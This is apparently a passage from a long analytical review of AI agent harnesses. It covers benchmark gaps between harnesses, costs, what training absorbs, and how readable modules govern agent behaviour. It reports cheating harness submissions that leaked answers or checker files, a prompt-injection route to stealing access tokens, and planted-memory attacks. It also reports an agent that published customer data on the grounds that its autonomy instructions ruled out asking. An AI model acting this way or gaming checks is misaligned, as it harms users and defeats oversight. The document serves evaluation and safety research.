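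The trend could also come from differences between developers. The two strongest models in the table are both Anthropic's, and two of the three with the largest losses are OpenAI's. GPT-6.1 Terra and Muse Wonder come from different developers and are only one index point apart, yet Terra lost 9.8 points and Muse Wonder 0.8. In two pairs of models from the same developer, the stronger model did no better. Terra's index is twice Luna's, and both lost the same amount. Fable 5.2 is stronger than Opus 5.5 and did slightly worse when its harness changed, though that difference may be noise.

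These comparisons suggest that the developer matters more than the model's strength, but they rest on six models that micjm picked for having the most extreme results. CAIS's figures instead suggest that strength matters, since the largest of its three models, all from OpenAI, lost much less than the two smaller ones. CAIS adds that the older GPT-5 lost 25 points. Together, the results indicate that strength may reduce the loss within a family, but that the developer matters at least as much across families.

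It seems unlikely that OpenAI's models lose more on leaving Codex just because Codex is a better harness for any model. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash did worse in Codex than in mini-SWE-agent. *Does your harness matter more than your model?*, from the Belgian research center imec, tested two open models on 64 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro and found Codex about level with Claude Code. Codex seems to suit OpenAI's models in particular, as one would expect if OpenAI uses its tools in training.

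This pattern is still slightly odd. OpenAI trains its coding models to do most of their work in the shell, so a harness with only a shell should be fairly familiar to them. The missing patch tool is one possible cause. Running the same models in the command-line harness with and without that tool would show whether it is.

### The large gaps on Terminal-Bench

The biggest score differences between harnesses for a single frontier model come from Terminal-Bench 2.0. The table gives published scores for Claude Opus 4.6. The lower two are from *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) and the upper two are from *Meta-Harness* (2026), which introduces an automatic search for better harness code.

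| Harness | Pass rate with Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| ForgeCode | 81.8% |
| Meta-Harness | 76.4% |
| Terminus-KIRA | 74.7% |
| Terminus-2 | 62.9% |

The gap between the bottom and top scores is 18.9 points. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, notes that such gaps are well above the standard errors of most leaderboard entries, which are based on five attempts per task. It links the gaps to how each harness runs commands, packs the context, recovers from errors and decides when to stop. It also notes that scores vary a lot between models in the same harness, so the harness can't explain all of the variation.

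Some of the gap probably comes from Terminus-KIRA being a better harness. Terminus-2 is deliberately minimal, and KRAFTON, which built Terminus-KIRA, argues that this leaves strong models with avoidable failures. Part of the improvement may be specific to Opus, the model KRAFTON tuned its harness for. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 6.3 points from the same change (68.5% to 74.8%) while Opus gained 11.8, though with 89 tasks the difference between those gains could be due to chance.

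Some of it comes from competition on a fixed set of tasks. *Meta-Harness* notes that several teams optimize directly for this benchmark. A harness repeatedly tuned to the same 89 tasks will do better on them than on new ones.

Some of it also came from leaked answers. *Does the Harness Matter?* (Huang and Sun, 2026) describes an audit by DebugML that found cheating in more than 28 submissions across nine benchmarks. Some Terminal-Bench harnesses gave the agent access to the files that check its work. Others inserted an instruction file, AGENTS.md, that contained answers. In one ForgeCode case, replacing the tainted runs with clean runs of the same model lowered the pass rate from 81.8% to 71.7%. This may be the Opus 4.6 entry, which has the same score. If so, ForgeCode's lead over Terminus-2 shrinks from 18.9 points to 8.8, and it falls behind Terminus-KIRA. *Meta-Harness* separately reports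 failing to reproduce ForgeCode's 81.8% from its public code.

Faulty tasks are a less likely cause. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks and corrected them in version 2.1. Scores rose by up to 12 points, but the ranking of 19 agents hardly changed.

These problems affect any estimate of how much harnesses contribute in general. *How good is your harness?* concludes from Terminal-Bench 2.0 that choosing the best harness gains about as much as choosing the best model. Huang and Sun found a much smaller harness effect on Agents' Last Exam, which has around 150 long professional tasks. Scores differed by 18 points between models in the same harness, but by only 5 or 6 points between harnesses running the same model, mostly from single runs. These harnesses were built for general computer work and had not had months of tuning to the benchmark,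 so the Agents' Last Exam result is the better guide for someone choosing a harness for their own work.

A few points can decide a comparison between leading models. R&D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026) shows two sets of Terminal-Bench 2.1 scores for the same Claude models, one from OpenAI and one that Anthropic obtained with mini-SWE-agent. Anthropic's scores are 0.9 to 3.8 points higher. Claude Mythos 5 trails GPT-5.5 by 3.7 points in OpenAI's figures but ties it at 88.0% in Anthropic's.

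### How the agent works and how it fails

A model can behave quite differently in two harnesses even when its pass rates are equal. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) tested Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5 in Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands on 50 terminal tasks. Each model's pass rates differed by at most 8 percentage points between harnesses, and most of these differences could be chance. But how the agent failed depended more on the harness than on the model. In Goose, it usually failed by stopping with the task unsolved. In OpenHands, both models more often submitted wrong solutions or ran out of turns. In OpenCode, they more often ran out of time, partly because that harness had no limit on turns.

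Wang and colleagues found that the harness often determines whether a question gets answered at all. They compared harnesses on two of their four kinds of medical task, calculations and searches through long patient records. On questions that every harness answered, scores usually differed by only 2 to 6 points, but the share of questions answered differed by up to 54 points. Much of the apparent difference in ability in these tests came from whether the agent wrote its answer where the grader could find it before time ran out.

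METR saw model behavior that suited one setting but not another. At the end of many runs in Codex, GPT-5 wrote a short report and offered to do more for a user who wasn't there. In Claude Code, Opus 4.5 once followed a four-step plan to the end, identified the result as poor, and submitted it anyway. METR suspects the to-do list encouraged this.

The evidence is less clear on how much the harness changes the work itself. Scale AI's *SWE Atlas is Complete* reports that models explore and search the code 1.5 to 2 times as much in their native harnesses as in others. In Arjmandi's test of Opus 4.8, however, the model made about twice as many tool calls in the neutral harness as in its native one. Liu and Han compared the sets of files that agents edited, on a scale where 1 means identical sets. Two runs in the same harness scored 0.80 and two runs in different harnesses scored 0.79, so the harness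 seems to have little effect on which files the model edits.

### What a swap costs

Costs differ more between harnesses than pass rates do, and they also depend on which model is paired with which harness. With Claude Opus 5.5 on the hard tasks, Liu and Han found that the most expensive harness cost 8% more per attempt than the cheapest. With GLM-5.3-Flash, an open model from Z.ai, the most expensive harness cost three to four times as much as the cheapest. One solved task cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode, with no detectable gain in passes from using Claude Code.

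The reason lies in what the harness sends with every call. If the fixed instructions and tool descriptions take up *P* tokens and each step adds *g* tokens to the history, then a run of *n* steps sends

n·P + g·n(n − 1)/2

tokens in total, as long as the harness doesn't shorten the history. *P* is about 16,600 in Claude Code, 7,000 in OpenCode and 800 in mini-SWE-agent, so mini-SWE-agent looks cheapest. But the second term grows with the square of the number of steps. DeepSeek-V4-Flash took 104 steps in Claude Code and 141 in mini-SWE-agent. If each step adds 500 tokens in both, that makes 4.4 million tokens in Claude Code and 5.0 million in mini-SWE-agent. Liu and Han did find that the lightest harness used the most tokens with this model.

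For a company that runs an open model on its own machines, time matters as well as tokens. At imec, 64 tasks with GLM-5.3-Flash took $22.80 of computing time in Codex and about $45 in Claude Code, which solved one task fewer. With Qwen3.8-27B, the difference was only about a dollar. (The agents had web access, so some may have looked up fixes, as they did in Liu and Han's early runs.)

Removing parts of a harness can save money without lowering the score. Huang and Sun removed the parts of OpenClaw that serve a personal assistant and kept the basic loop. The smaller harness scored about the same on Agents' Last Exam at 41% lower cost and in 60% less time. Liu and Han cite a study of 35 successive releases of one harness that found token use nearly doubled while the score didn't significantly improve.

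Very large ratios in token use are somewhat suspect, because harnesses count tokens differently. Vats and Golev report that OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose. Goose's figure for Qwen is 28,142 tokens per solved task, or about 13,500 per attempt and 750 per turn. An agent that resends its instructions and history every turn could hardly use so few, so Goose's count is probably incomplete. Vats and Golev list differences in accounting as a possible cause. The ratio is only 1.4 to 1.8 between OpenCode and OpenHands, whose counts include the same kinds of tokens.

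Arjmandi had the same problem. The first version of the study reported that the neutral harness cost 2.6 times as much per solved task as the native one with Opus, and 1.8 times as much with GPT-5.5, but the software had counted the neutral harness's cached tokens twice. The corrected ratios are 1.3 to 1.6 for Opus and 1.2 for GPT-5.5. The Opus ratio is still uncertain because 58 runs on the Anthropic account ended without a usage record. Depending on which harness the missing charges came from, the neutral one could have cost 0.7 to 2.3 times as much as the native one.

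## Which harness functions the model can take over, and which remain outside

A harness performs several functions for the model, and the model can learn through training to perform only some of them itself. Sorting the functions by what they supply helps show which.

| What the function supplies | Example | What training can move into the model |
|---|---|---|
| Advice the model could work out itself | "Reproduce the bug before fixing it" | All of it, in principle |
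| Information the model can't otherwise see | Test results, a user's preferences | The habit of looking, but not the facts |
| Computation beyond the context window | Storing a long history, running fresh copies of the model | Skill in using it, but not the storage or the extra runs |
| Permissions the model must not grant itself | Access to passwords or protected files | Caution, but not enforcement |

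Advice is text that a good enough model could write for itself from the rest of its input, so the weights can in principle replace it. They can't replace information that is missing from the rest of the input. Suppose two users type the same request about the same code, but one wants speed and the other wants readability. If the harness doesn't pass on the preference, the model receives identical input both times and chooses its actions with the same probabilities. If both kinds of user are equally common, no amount of training can satisfy more than half of them on average. The model could learn to ask, but the harness would still have to carry the question to the user and bring back the answer.

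One component can belong in several rows. A tool that automatically runs the tests supplies both a reminder to test, which is advice, and the test results, which are information. The table describes only what training could absorb, and whether a particular training run does absorb it depends on what the reward favors.

### Skills that stayed and tools that didn't

*HarnessAdapt-RL*, the method in *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model*, changes the harness while the model learns. The model, Qwen3.5-9B, starts in mini-swe-agent and trains with GRPO. A second model compares two attempts at the same task and writes a "skill", a note of about 100 words on what kind of repair the bug needs and why, without file names or code. A third model looks for problems that recur across tasks and writes tools and hooks. A hook is a small program that reacts to what the agent does, for example by warning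 it when it repeats a command. The system keeps a new tool or hook only if it raises either the pass rate or the share of attempts usable for training without lowering the other.

The researchers removed all skills before testing. They also tried two other kinds of written guidance, keeping the plain harness each time. The scores are averages over SWE-bench Verified, Multilingual and Pro.

| Guidance during training | Average pass rate without guidance |
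|---|---|
| None (ordinary GRPO) | 35.3% |
| General repair procedures | 34.1% |
| Hints that name the file and the edit | 32.7% |
| Skills that explain the kind of repair | 38.3% |

Over all 1,442 test tasks, the model scored 2.8 points higher when trained with skills than with ordinary GRPO (95% interval 1.0 to 4.6). The specific hints produced more successes during training, but the model then did worse on the test than if it had never had them. The hints shortened its runs by about 41% because it could skip much of the work of finding the faulty code, which it had to do without hints in the test.

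The result was different for tools and hooks. The next table compares two models trained with skills. Each cell gives the pass rate in the plain harness, followed by the pass rate with the final tools and hooks.

| Benchmark | Trained without the tools | Trained with the tools |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | 52.2% → 54.2% | 52.8% → 57.6% |
| Multilingual | 28.0% → 33.3% | 29.6% → 37.3% |
| Pro | 34.6% → 36.9% | 35.0% → 39.7% |

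The second model scores up to 7.7 points lower without the tools and hooks. In the plain harness, it leads the first model by only 0.7 points (−0.9 to 2.3), though it should beat that model there if it had learned to do the work of the tools and hooks itself. The tools raise its score by 2.5 points more than they raise the first model's (1.0 to 4.2). Training taught it to use the tools, and there is little sign that it learned to do without them. *HarnessForge* (2026), which also adapts both the model and the harness, likewise found that matched pairs work substantially better than mismatched ones.

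Most of these tools do things the model could do through the shell, such as limiting the output of a search or restoring a file. So the sorting doesn't explain why they weren't absorbed. The training schedule might. In the second of two passes through the data, the model got skills for only 512 of the 1,058 tasks, so it practiced on the rest without them. The tools were always there, and a model that always has a tool earns nothing by learning to manage without it. Withdrawing the tools on half the tasks would test this explanation. (The results also come from one small model, with one training run per setup.)

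Training can even weaken useful behavior such as running tests. With the first set of tools held fixed, the average number of test runs per attempt fell from 2.83 early in the first pass to 1.21 early in the second, even though the model had a testing tool and reminders to use it. The number also fell under ordinary GRPO, by 45%. The researchers don't establish why. In response, their system built the tests into the tool that prepares the final patch, which moved the function further into the harness.

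### A history that outgrows the window

*Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) compares two ways of handling a long history in the same harness. The control sends the whole history at every step and stops when the context window is full. The alternative starts shortening old tool results once the prompt reaches half the window. It keeps the newest four results complete and only the beginning and end of older ones. The permitted length halves each time a result's age doubles.

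Qwen3.6-35B-A3B attempted the same 169 tasks from SWE-bench Verified with three window sizes.

| Context window | Solved with full history | Solved with shortening |
|---|---|---|
| 20,480 tokens | 43 | 72 |
| 43,008 tokens | 76 | 87 |
| 262,144 tokens | 102 | 101 |

Shortening helped a great deal in the tight window but not at all in the wide one. The wide window also helped more than shortening did. On these tasks, a model with a large enough window doesn't need shortening, but it hasn't learned anything that replaces it and would need it again on longer tasks.

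The gain of 29 tasks probably overstates what shortening would add to an ordinary harness. Most production harnesses summarize the history when it is full and continue, but Lewis's control had to stop at that point. The runs with shortening also made about twice as many model calls in total. In addition, the harness with shortening interrupts repeated failures and corrects a few predictable command errors, and Lewis didn't measure the effects of these features separately.

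### A harness that lets the model call itself

Some inputs are too long for any context window. *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, 2026) studies the Recursive Language Model, a harness that keeps the input in a Python session instead of the prompt. The model writes code that searches the input, cuts it into pieces and sends them to fresh copies of the model. The original model then combines their answers.

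Suppose the job is to count the complaints in a file of customer messages, and each model call reads 8,000 tokens. A 32,000-token file takes four calls and a 256,000-token file takes 32. Each call is the same length in both cases, and the same code can divide both files. A model that has learned to do the short job can therefore already do the long one.

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B with GRPO on short versions of six tasks and tested it on versions 2 to 64 times longer. In the recursive harness, scores on the long versions rose along with scores on the short ones. When the model had to read everything in its prompt, it often learned the short tasks better but improved less on the long ones. In a harness that allowed code but no calls to copies of the model, it also did well on tasks that a program can solve, such as tracing links through a graph, but struggled on tasks that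 required a model to read and judge every piece of the input.

In a recursive harness, the model learns how to divide the work, while the harness still stores the input and runs the copies of the model. The BrowseComp-Plus benchmark consists of questions about a collection of roughly 456 million tokens. The newer Qwen3.8-27B scored 0 on it from its prompt alone and 64.8 in the recursive harness without special training.

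Training can make the model much better at using these harness functions. Fine-tuning Qwen3.8-27B on about 9,500 recorded runs raised its average score on eight benchmarks from 46.1 to 58.5, and the share of runs in which it called a copy of itself from 43% to 97%. The training tasks were artificial, but their designers knew which kinds of task the benchmarks contain, so gains on other kinds may be smaller.

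Advising the model was a poor substitute for training it. In another test, the model had to solve four tasks in a row, and it completed 55.2% of these chains. With a hint to hand the remaining tasks to a fresh copy of itself, it completed 47.2%. After fine-tuning on examples of the same strategy, it completed 77.5%.

### What Anthropic removed and what it kept

The Anthropic engineer who built the harness for long programming projects described earlier gives the most detailed account of a developer removing harness components. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish its work early as it neared its own estimate of its context limit. Summarizing the history didn't fix this, so the harness cleared the context and started a fresh agent with a handoff file. Opus 4.5 largely didn't have this problem, so the engineer removed the resets, which Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes as "dead weight"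 on the newer model.

The engineer dropped the sprints for Opus 4.6 but kept the planner and the evaluator. Without the planner, the model started building straight away and produced an application with fewer features. The evaluator, a separate agent that clicks through the finished application, still caught real faults, such as a record button in a music program that switched on and off without capturing any sound. The evaluator now ran once, at the end, and was worth its cost only on work near the limit of what Opus 4.6 could do alone.

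An earlier attempt to cut the harness back all at once did not match the original's performance, and it was hard to tell which parts mattered. The engineer therefore removed one component at a time. The evidence still comes from a few expensive runs that the engineer judged personally. One run took about four hours and cost $124.

Claude Code's system prompt is a broader test of whether models still need written advice. It shrank from 188 lines to 169 when Sonnet 4.5 came out, according to *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* (2025). Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that the company has removed more than 80% of the prompt for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. For example, Anthropic replaced a strict rule against writing comments with an instruction to match the surrounding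 code. The old rule was advice in the sense used here, because the model can see that code.

The 80% figure overstates how much the model absorbed, because Anthropic moved some of the text instead of deleting it. It put instructions for code review and verification into files that Claude loads when needed, and instructions for using tools into the tools' own descriptions. Anthropic also added functions, including automatic memory and a tool search that keeps tool descriptions out of the context until they are needed. The harness as a whole was not thin. TechTalks' *Why harness engineering is becoming the new AI moat* (2026) reports that a packaging error in March 2026 exposed about 512,000 lines of Claude Code, although line count is a poor measure of how much the code affects the model's choices.

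### Permissions and outside records

In an early design of Anthropic's hosted agents, the code Claude wrote ran in the same container as the user's access tokens, which give access to other services. An attacker could hide instructions in text the agent reads (prompt injection) and get the agent to reveal the tokens.

Training can make these attacks less likely to succeed, but if a model resists 99.9% of them, about ten in 10,000 attempts still succeed. Anthropic instead moved the tokens out of the container, so this kind of attack can't steal them. For the version-control system Git, setup code connects the repository in advance, so the agent can upload its work without handling the token. For other services, a separate program fetches the credentials from a vault and makes the call.

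This function has to stay outside the model, however good the model becomes, because it must work even when the model is wrong or has been deceived. Records meant for outsiders must also be kept outside the model. *The Empire, Long Divided, Must Unite* (Dai, 2026) compared the source code of three open harnesses and found that none keeps a tamper-evident log that an outside party could check without trusting the software. The model's own account of what it did can't replace such a log, even if the account is honest, because the auditor would have to trust the model.

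### The forecast of absorption

McAteer expects models to keep taking over harness functions until those that remain mainly serve human attention rather than the model. The best precedent is reasoning. Noam Brown, who worked on OpenAI's o1, recalls in Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations* that developers once built elaborate systems that called GPT-4o many times to get it to reason. Reasoning models then did this without the extra structure, and adding it often made their results worse. Brown expects today's harnesses to be "washed away by scale" too, and advises developers not to spend six months building something they may have to throw out six months later.

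The model can reasonably be expected to take over the harness's advice, since reinforcement learning can train it to do what good advice describes, as it does with planning. Developers also see where their agents keep failing and can build training tasks around those failures.

The forecasters' examples suggest limits to what the model can take over, though. Brown recommends that companies collect data for fine-tuning because future models often won't contain it, which puts that data in the information row. Will Brown of Prime Intellect, which builds reinforcement-learning environments, expects context management to be "learned, not scaffolded", according to the summary in Sequoia Capital's *Building the GitHub for RL Environments*. The example is the Recursive Language Model, in which the model learns to manage its context but a harness still holds the data.

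### The Binding Constraint Thesis

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, defend a claim that sounds like the opposite. They argue that on long tasks, the choice of harness often matters more than the choice among comparable frontier models. Let B(M, H) be the score of model M in harness H. They compare two variances:

HV(M) = Var_H[B(M, H)], the spread across harnesses for one model

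MV(H) = Var_M[B(M, H)], the spread across models in one harness

The thesis is that HV is often at least as large as MV. The supporting argument is that a model has access only to what the harness puts in its context. A better model makes fewer mistakes, but it still can't correct an error that doesn't appear there. This argument is strong for the information and computation rows of the table but weaker for advice, which a model can learn to supply.

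The experiment tested GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 using three harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with two runs per pair. The minimal harness has no retries, context compression or checks. The improved harness adds compression and retries, and the full harness also adds self-checks, loop detection and the ability to return to an earlier state.

| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
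|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

Going from the minimal to the full harness added 8.5 to 13 points, while the best and worst models in any one harness were at most 5 points apart. The average HV was 18.48 and the average MV was 2.37, a ratio of 7.8.

The harness effect looks real, but the ratio means little, because the model variance could be pure noise. In Liu and Han's tests, rerunning a pair changed the outcome of 13% of hard tasks. At that rate, the average of two runs on 100 tasks has a noise variance of

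10,000 × (0.13 / 2) / 200 ≈ 3.25 squared percentage points

With three equally good models, MV would then be about two thirds of that, or 2.2, which is close to the measured 2.37. The order of two models also reverses between harnesses in six of nine comparisons, which Zhang, Xu and colleagues take as evidence that model and harness interact. Ranking the models at random in each harness would give 4.5 reversals on average, so six is weak evidence.

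The selection also favors the thesis, because the models were chosen for having similar scores and the harnesses were designed to differ. Other comparisons also find large effects. *Mingbird* (2026) cites a study in which the harness changed one model's score by up to 28 points on GAIA, a test of general assistants. But Liu and Han found only a 0.2-point average difference between Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent. Adding missing functions to a harness can help a lot, even if choosing between two finished harnesses matters little.

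### How both forecasts can be right

The absorption forecast concerns one component over time. Write M_g for the model of generation *g*, and H∖c for the harness without component *c*. The component's contribution is

D_g(c) = B(M_g, H) − B(M_g, H∖c)

Absorption means that D_g(c) shrinks as *g* increases. The Binding Constraint Thesis compares the spread across harnesses with the spread across models at one moment, so it does not show whether a particular component keeps its value.

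Suppose two models score 50 and 51 in harness A, and 60 and 61 in harness B, which adds one component. Their successors score 80 and 81 in both harnesses, so they no longer need the component. If a new harness C then raises their scores to 90 and 91, the choice of harness still matters more than the choice between the two models. Anthropic's engineer expects something like this, writing that the space of interesting harnesses "moves" rather than shrinking. Zhang, Xu and colleagues note that harnesses have grown more complex as models have improved, but this doesn't refute absorption either, because developers may have added new functions while old ones became redundant.

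### One harness across several generations

Nobody seems to have tested the same harness across several generations of models while removing its components one at a time. *RRSI* (2026) assumes that each model has its own best harness, so developers have to search for it again with every release. *DarwinX* (2026), which searches for better harnesses around a fixed model, does not establish how much of a harness still works after the model is changed, but says that an experiment to find out would take few resources.

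Two of the studies above come close, because they put an older and a newer Qwen model through the same harness without retuning it.

| What the harness adds | Gain for the older model | Gain for the newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Context shortening in a 20,480-token window | Qwen3.6: 29 more tasks out of 169 | Qwen3.8: 22 more tasks out of 169 |
| Recursive harness instead of a plain prompt | Qwen3-30B-A3B: −7.3 points | Qwen3.8-27B: +15.6 points |

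Neither row shows clear absorption. The newer model still solved many more tasks with shortening than without, as expected, since better weights don't enlarge a context window that the experimenter has fixed. The recursive harness hurt the older model and helped the newer one, probably because a model must write good code and delegate sensibly to benefit from the harness. The models in each row differ in architecture as well as generation.

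Tests with weaker and stronger models from the same period give mixed results on which gain more from a better harness. In *HarnessX* (2026), an automatic search for better harnesses added 44.0 points for Qwen3.5-9B on household tasks, 20.9 for GPT-5.4 and 11.2 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Weaker models have more room to improve, which explains part of the difference. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) found that the stronger model of each family gained more, but each model had to rewrite its own harness, so the results measure skill at designing harnesses as well as the benefit of having one. One of the weaker models, GPT-5.6 Luna, kept deleting history that it needed and ended up 9.2 points below where it started.

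A survey, *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026), concludes that models of intermediate ability benefit most from the rules and procedures a harness adds. Weak models can't follow them, and strong models need them mainly on long, complex tasks. If so, a component's value rises and then falls as models improve, and a comparison of two generations could show either a rise or a fall. An experiment would therefore need at least three generations from one developer and would have to remove functions from each row of the sorting separately. The survey also reports that runtime checks and memory stores carry over between models far better than the wording of prompts, which suggests that written advice will be the first part of a harness to go out of date.

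## What this means for agents built from separate modules

Many people who build agents from separate modules want to be able to replace the model and also to control the agent through text that anyone can read and change, such as a goal, a plan or a list of memories. Most of the evidence so far is about replacement and task success. A new model could solve as many tasks as the old one and still treat the written goals differently, so we need separate evidence that the text controls the agent.

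### The case for readable modules

Seth Herd, in *Capabilities and alignment of LLM cognitive architectures*, argues that agents such as AutoGPT offer an unusually practical route to safe AI. The user writes the agent's goals in English, and the harness repeats them to the model as often as necessary. The agent's memories and plans are also text. A developer can add an ethical goal alongside a practical one, have the agent check its plans against both, and have it ask for human review when a plan might violate either. Herd thinks the "alignment tax", the extra burden of making a system safe, may be very low, because companies will build such agents anyway and already need them to follow the goals they are given. The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also stress that people can read the goals these agents store.

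In *The Open Agency Model*, Eric Drexler argues for "open agencies" instead of single, opaque agents. In an open agency, people provide guidance and delegate planning and implementation to AI systems, with a time limit and a budget for each task. People also keep developing and redirecting the systems, whereas they may get only one chance to set the goals of a single dominant agent. Drexler later applied the idea to language models, which can readily play many roles.

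A commenter on *The Open Agency Model* raises two fair objections, that a single agent can also have a time limit and a budget, and that separate systems might collude. Separate roles also help less when the same model plays all of them. In *The Harness Is the Model*, Huyut (2026) tested models as customer-service agents in a simulated bank, with and without a second copy of the model reviewing every action. The reviewer cut rule violations from 9.6% of episodes to 6.4%. But in cases about withdrawing from a loan, which has a 14-day limit, the agents were right 66.7% of the time with or without the reviewer, probably because it made the same mistakes in counting days.

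Herd acknowledges that the written reasoning may not match the computation behind it, that the agent may write far more than anyone can check, and that its interpretation of its goals may drift as it learns. Herd has since come to suspect that building such agents is the best available option, partly because other routes to advanced AI won't reason in English, but admits this may be wishful thinking.

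### Why the text may stop governing the agent

The worry about interpretation becomes more pressing when developers train the model inside the harness. One can set it out as an argument:

1. A written module makes an agent safer only if the text determines what the agent does.
2. The text has no effect except through the model, which reads it and chooses an action.
3. Training rewards actions for their results, usually without checking whether they followed from the text.
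4. A model can therefore learn its own way of planning, and its own reading of the goal field, as long as these earn the same reward in training.
5. Outside the situations it trained on, the text may no longer determine what the agent does, even though people can still read and edit it.

Suppose the goal field contains "Fix the bug without changing the public interface" in every training run, and the tests fail if the interface changes. A model that follows the field earns the same reward as one that has learned never to change the interface. If a user later edits the field to allow interface changes, only the model that follows the field will adjust its behavior.

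The argument's second premise holds for goals, plans and memories, but not for permission checks. Rewards can also cover conduct, as Cursor's penalty for abandoned to-do items does. And the argument shows only that drift is possible, since nobody seems to have measured how closely the same model follows a goal field before and after training in a harness.

There is some evidence that a model can interpret the same text in different ways. *V³AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which the user asks Kimi-K3, running in Codex, to make a company's support files downloadable without a login. In one run, the model noted that this would expose customers' data and considered pausing. It then reasoned that the harness's instruction to work autonomously ruled out asking for confirmation, and it published the files. In another run, with the same weights and text, the model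 took the instruction to be about finishing tasks, not about setting aside its judgment on safety, and it stopped. A new model could easily make one of these interpretations more common.

### Present, read and in control

Adding a module to the harness may not change what the agent does, because the model may never see the module's output or may see it and not act on it. Both happened with Huyut's bank, in a harness where the agent could consult the bank's 40-section manual only through a search tool. The agent never retrieved a relevant section in 111 of 624 episodes, and it broke a rule in 17.1% of those 111. It also broke a rule in 10.3% of the episodes where it did retrieve one.

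Showing that a model has registered a module requires examining the model's internal activations. *Plans Fade Fast* (2026) replays the same run with and without a written plan in the context and compares the activations. A difference shows that the added text affected the computation, but the cause may just be the longer context. The paper therefore lists controls that such a test needs, including filler of the same length and plans with their steps shuffled. Even with those controls, a difference in activations doesn't necessarily change the model's actions.

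The most direct test of control is to edit the module and see whether the agent's actions change to match. Choose a decision that the module should settle, and write two versions, *a* and *b*, that require different actions. Run the same tasks from the same starting state with each version, several times, and compute

G = P(agent does what *b* requires | *b*) − P(agent does what *b* requires | *a*)

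Suppose a customer asks for a €120 refund, which version *a* of the goal field forbids and version *b* requires. An agent that pays in 95% of runs under *b* and 5% under *a* has a G of 90 points, so the field controls whether it pays. An agent that pays in 90% of runs under *b* and 85% under *a* has a G of only 5 points and is paying for some other reason. The test also needs a placebo edit, such as a paraphrase of the goal, to show how much behavior changes when the meaning stays the same.

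*Computation, Not Memory* (2026) tests how editing the notes an agent has written during a run affects its next command. Two small Qwen models noted which files were locked and planned what to do. The experimenters then switched one file's recorded status between locked and unlocked. As a control, they rewrote the original status in capital letters, which had almost no effect. Changing a file from locked to unlocked made the command to move it about 67 times as likely in one model and 4.5 times as likely in the other (the log-probability rose by 4.2 and 1.5), but that command never became either model's first choice. Across both kinds of edit, the decision whether to move the file changed in only one pair of runs.

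The edited note clearly affected the model but didn't determine its behavior, perhaps partly because the experimenters left the rest of the text unchanged. One trace listed a file as unlocked but still included "don't touch", a conclusion the model had reached earlier. The model may therefore have been following its plan all along, even after the fact behind it had changed. Someone who corrects an agent's notes partway through a run should also delete the conclusions drawn from them, or make the agent plan again.

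The experiments on SWE-agent's standard plan amount to a much larger edit test, with 21,120 runs under eight versions of the plan. Liu and colleagues scored how closely each run followed its plan by multiplying three numbers and taking the cube root. One is the share of the plan's phases that occurred, another is the share that occurred in the right order, and the last falls below 1 if the run included phases outside the plan. A run that finds the code and patches it, but skips the reproduction and validation phases, scores

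(0.5 × 0.5 × 1)^(1/3) ≈ 0.63

A high score for following a plan doesn't prove that the plan determined what the agent did. Devstral kept mostly to the standard phases without any plan, so it would score well on a plan with those phases even if it ignored the plan. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) makes the related point that task success can also come from memorization or chance.

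Text can also change an agent's results without steering it as intended. When Liu and colleagues added sensible phases to the plan, such as running the project's existing tests first, agents sometimes solved fewer problems. This was most likely when the new phase didn't fit the model's usual approach. On the harder problems of SWE-Bench Pro, agents followed their plans 13% less closely on average.

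A module that passes the edit test also gives control to anyone who can write to it. For example, an agent that faithfully follows its written memory will also follow a planted memory. *HarnessSafe* (2026) tests attacks that enter an agent's stored state and take effect when the user later makes an ordinary request.

### Does a safety evaluation carry over to another harness?

On average, the harness can make little difference to a safety score. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) gave six models the same questions on bias, truthfulness, unnecessary refusals and sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them). The models answered directly and through three harness designs, giving 60,112 scored answers. A reasoning loop and a design with a critic each changed the overall score by less than a point. A design that splits each question among several model calls lowered it by 7.3 points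 (95% interval 6.4 to 8.1), but it often dropped the answer options from multiple-choice questions, so part of the drop may come from the change in test format.

The averages hide large effects in opposite directions. With the splitting design, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 16.8 points lower on the sycophancy questions, while Llama 4 scored 18.8 points higher. The models were also only answering questions, and agents can do more harm by taking actions.

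The best evidence that safety results carry over from one harness to another comes from *SABER* (2026), which tested the actions of 13 models in three harnesses on 100 coding tasks that offered chances to do damage. The average share of runs that caused harm was 70.5%, 67.8% and 68.0% in the three harnesses, excluding runs in which the agent failed to do the work. The models also ranked in roughly the same order in each harness, with rank correlations between 0.83 and 0.89.

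The result depends on which runs are counted, though. The agents failed in 11.3% of runs in the first harness and in 22.1% and 20.9% in the other two. Harmful runs fell from roughly 63% of all runs to 53% and 54%. A company that moved from the first harness to one of the others would see fewer harmful runs because its agent would fail more often.

Feng and colleagues found much larger differences. They built 212 coding tasks, each with a risk such as a dependency that steals passwords, and made a harmless version of every task that needs the same skills. Programs, rather than another model, checked whether harm had occurred. An agent's safety score includes only tasks whose harmless version it solved in all four runs, so it can't score as safe merely because it lacks the skills. The table gives the percentage of those tasks on which at least one of four runs did harm, so the risk in any single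 run is lower.

| Model | Mini-SWE-agent | Codex | Claude Code | OpenCode | Pi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
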